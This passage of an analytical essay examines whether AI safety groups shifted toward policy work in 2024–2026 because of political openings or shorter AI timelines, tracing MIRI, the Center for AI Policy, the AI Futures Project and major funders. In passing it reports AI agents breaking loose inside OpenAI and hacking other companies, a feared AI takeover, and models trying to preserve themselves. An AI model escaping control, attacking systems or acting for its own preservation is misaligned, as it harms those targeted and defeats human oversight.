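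So a group that worked wherever officials were receptive could have turned to the states in 2025. Green-Lowe considered doing so but decided against it. He thought Washington could override a state law or pressure a governor, as California's own members of Congress had done over SB 1047, and that AI companies could outspend a state. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the entire Civil Division of California's Department of Justice cost $20 million. Congress rarely repeals its own laws, so he preferred a small chance of a durable federal law to a better chance of a fragile state law. An advocate who felt very short of time would probably have chosen the states.

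Federal politics shifted again in autumn 2026, after some accidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI that May and began hacking other companies in July. On 14 September, Trump was still calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). But in October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the task force, at its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting.

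In November the president told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A safety group could have found an official to talk to in Washington that month, but it had little reason to expect a law.

### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes unusually detailed timelines and says when it revises them. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI fully automating computer programming early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. This was one possible path, and not all of its writers thought it was the most likely.

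The group's timelines got longer during 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised this figure to about 75% in July. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it slightly later than that, because growth in computing power and research staff would probably slow.

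The forecasts then reversed in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. By August, both forecasts had shortened only slightly further (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

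The big revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive of the group's models.

In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI progress. They meant AI that could replace a company's human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Kokotajlo had previously expected it soonest, giving even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Others also revised their forecasts after METR's report, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of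 the new ones.

Politics and forecasts therefore moved apart after 2024, but not for the whole period:

| Period | Federal politics | Forecasts | What the two causes would favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to spring 2025 | Less receptive | Shorter | Leaving federal policy (opportunity), staying (timelines) |
| Rest of 2025 | Unreceptive | Longer at the AI Futures Project | Less federal policy, on both counts |
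| January to September 2026 | Unreceptive, while states passed laws | Shorter | State law (opportunity), faster measures (timelines) |
| October and November 2026 | Slightly more receptive | Much shorter | Policy that works quickly, on both counts |

The forecasts in the first row come from several sources. Berger wrote in March 2025 that timelines had seemingly shortened, and 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI the same month. Those months are the clearest part of the test, but they are much shorter than the time it takes to hire someone.

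AI timelines lengthened too little in 2025 to test whether longer timelines would send people back to research. Even at its longest, Kokotajlo's median forecast put an automated coder only about four years away, so a ten-year research program would still have looked hopeless to him.

The forecasts of November 2026 do test the other way the strategy could end, which is that too little time is left for laws to work. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before then. If that estimate is right, the audits are about as likely as not to come too late.

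They asked for something faster, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also called for a pause. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. This fits the prediction that people with very short timelines will give up on slow legislation and turn to whoever can act soonest, in this case the companies first. But the AI Futures Project's interest in policy came before its biggest forecast revision. It had already published *AI 2040: Plan A* and proposals for American regulation that summer, when its forecasts had barely moved.

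### The Center for AI Policy closes

Green-Lowe's group shut down in 2025, about two years after it began. Kraus, who wrote its newsletter, gave the reason as "a lack of funding". The staff didn't choose to stop. They had a rewritten bill, had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn. So although the group was founded to use a policy window and shut down a few months after that window closed, its closure fits the opportunity explanation less well than the timing suggests.

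The former employee's essay, published that September, explains in more detail why the money ran out. The group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and argued about its direction, and two of its founders left early. Funders also held advocacy to a higher standard than research, because bad advocacy can make an issue partisan or lock in a poor law, while bad research usually just wastes money. The writer had originally blamed funders' general dislike of advocacy, but gave more weight to the group's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders.

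Politics may have made donors more cautious. A funder who believed, as Berger partly did, that advocates had already provoked a backlash would be reluctant to pay for more lobbying. This is a guess, because no funder has publicly given it as the reason for turning the group down.

*And the need for more AIS advocacy work* also argues that short timelines were not driving funding. It estimates that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, and that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. The essay says this made little sense if transformative AI might be five years away, and that many funders were acting as if it were decades away. The spending estimate is very rough because many grants are private, and the essay gives a 90% confidence range of 1% to 15% for advocacy's share. Funders who expected transformative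 AI soon could also have good reasons to choose quick technical work over lobbying. Still, if short timelines had driven the field's move into policy, it would presumably have paid for more advocates.

One commenter suspected that leading donors were reluctant because they had financial or family ties to AI companies. The writer doubted that profit was the motive, but thought some funders might trust the companies more.

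Preparing for the next opening only works for groups that can pay their staff until it comes. The center had prepared for a warning shot, but it closed about a year before AI agents started hacking companies. Its former employee had put together a package of internal documents for any successor, and knew of no other advocacy group that was still developing a bill as ambitious as the center's.

### MIRI expands

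MIRI expanded its outreach and policy work after the political opening closed, the opposite of what the political opportunity explanation would predict. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and it reached the New York Times bestseller list. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book and a longer draft of an international agreement soon after. By December it had about seven people working on communications. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly about governance.

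MIRI's plans hardly mention the federal reversal. MIRI (2025) told donors that its conversations with policymakers felt "meaningfully more productive" than a year before, and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced them. This was a fundraising appeal, so it probably emphasized good news. But it may well be accurate, since MIRI needed to worry only a few politicians, and the book could still reach them under a president who disliked regulation. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

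MIRI also extended its work beyond the United States, though it still worked mostly on the American federal government. Its staff took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for AI, its chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and one of its researchers spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers.

In the same appeal, MIRI wrote that the next few years might be "an especially important window of opportunity". It was again describing an opportunity, a year after telling donors that it had changed strategy because alignment research had failed.

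MIRI nearly met its one stated exit condition when its fundraiser at the end of 2025 brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a goal of $6 million. In January an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than MIRI had spent in all of 2025. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. After that, MIRI had no financial reason to scale back.

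MIRI continued its public outreach for the rest of 2026. According to its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), it published an opinion piece in The Hill and started AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel. In November it launched an advertising campaign, which it planned to run in cinemas and at outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a forum user objected that the advertisement never explained what superintelligence was or why it would be dangerous, and guessed that many viewers might confuse it with Trump's rebranding of AI as "Super Intelligence".

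### Coefficient Giving funds more of both

Berger's review of 2024 comes closest to describing an opportunity-driven retreat from policy by a major organization. He called policy progress that year "disappointing" and technical safety research "increasingly fruitful", and announced that Open Philanthropy planned to commit at least $40 million to technical work within a few months, nearly as much as its total for all of 2024. Trump had just revoked the executive order. Berger also thought timelines had shortened, so his plan is the opposite of what we would expect if shorter timelines generally moved money from research into policy.

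He explained that better models finally let researchers observe things they had only predicted, such as a model trying to preserve itself. Experiments on existing models can be quick, so even a funder in a great hurry could pay for them.

Berger did not cut policy work to pay for this, and the governance team had just issued its first public call for proposals. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving a month later, advertised for one or two policy advisers in Washington and said it wanted to "substantially expand" its American AI policy work. Advisers who took on grantmaking would each direct $10–30 million in their first year.

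Neither explanation predicts this expansion very well. Washington had been unreceptive for most of a year, and the AI Futures Project's timelines were getting longer, though Open Philanthropy's own forecasts may not have followed the same trend. The advertisement listed staff capacity as the main constraint, as the 2023 one had, so some of the expansion was probably an old plan that the organization was still trying to carry out. It may also have been preparing for a friendlier government, or expecting the current one to accept smaller requests.

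The goals in the advertisement suggest the last of these. They were greater transparency about what the most advanced systems can do, security standards, testing for national security risks, and a government better able to anticipate dangers. They did not include licensing, which Muehlhauser had wanted in 2023 for developers and for large collections of chips.

When its successor advertised again in spring 2026, the reasons it gave did include short timelines. The expansion had therefore begun before the organization publicly gave that reason.

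### Security, coalitions and elections

Other groups adjusted their requests similarly. The Center for AI Policy rewrote its bill in April 2025 to suit Republicans, giving more work to private auditors and less to a government agency. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm focused on chip security, including ways to verify where exported chips are. The AI Policy Network, which had lobbied Congress since early 2024, presented superintelligence as a national security problem and put a former Defense Department official in charge of its lobbying. None of this required anyone to change their mind about extinction, since a senator who doesn't want to regulate American companies may still want to keep their chips out of China.

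PauseAI changed its message least. Its first protest had seven people, but by September 2025 its American branch had more than 15 local groups and had held over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. It was still asking for a global treaty to ban superintelligence. Its growth through the federal reversal is consistent with a group that started because it thought time was short, but also with one whose cause was becoming more popular.

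In March 2026 PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), together with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. An endorsement is thin evidence of how a group is doing, and ControlAI's shows little more than that it was still campaigning, with new allies. Those allies are notable because unions and churches have members who vote. In 2023 safety groups had mostly collected signatures from scientists and executives, who impress officials.

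Some of the field's supporters also started spending on elections. By contrast, Leading the Future, a political action committee (a body that raises money to influence elections), had started in 2025 to discourage politicians from regulating AI, with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin, it reported no new donations for the latest quarter before the November 2026 midterms, while committees that favored AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Politicians elected that month take office in January 2027, so the safety supporters' spending makes most sense for a donor who expects laws to still matter for at least another year or two, or who wants allies in Congress in case of an emergency.

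### What staying in policy can show

Most of the organizations stayed in policy after the federal reversal. The timeline explanation predicts this, but their staffing also gave them a reason to stay. By 2025 they had hired publicists, lobbyists and lawyers, who can't easily switch to running experiments on neural networks. The Center for AI Policy's three lobbyists, for example, each had at least ten years' experience in Washington. An organization with employees like these tends to conclude that lobbying is still worthwhile.

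Funding is a better predictor than motives of which organizations lasted. MIRI and the Center for AI Policy both wanted to continue, and both thought that AI might kill everyone. MIRI got $10 million from a single donor, Moskovitz, in 2026, while the Center for AI Policy couldn't make payroll. Comparing only the survivors' motives would leave out organizations that had the same motives but no donor, so it makes sense to look at donors' reasons too. In 2023, Moskovitz cited shorter timelines in explaining why he expected to give more, but MIRI's announcement of the 2026 gift doesn't include his reasons.

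A group that hopes for a new opening also looks the same from outside as one that feels urgency. Green-Lowe's group worked hard every week even though it thought Congress might not act for years. Telling them apart requires knowing whether a group's plans depended on a date, and the plans of Green-Lowe's group explicitly did not.

The best test is an organization that had money, could do either research or policy work, and was free to choose between them. Open Philanthropy comes closest, and it expanded both. MIRI had the money but little interest in returning to research, although it kept a small alignment program. At the end of 2024 it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so it could have continued its policy work through 2026 without new donations, even if timeline forecasts or politics in Washington changed.
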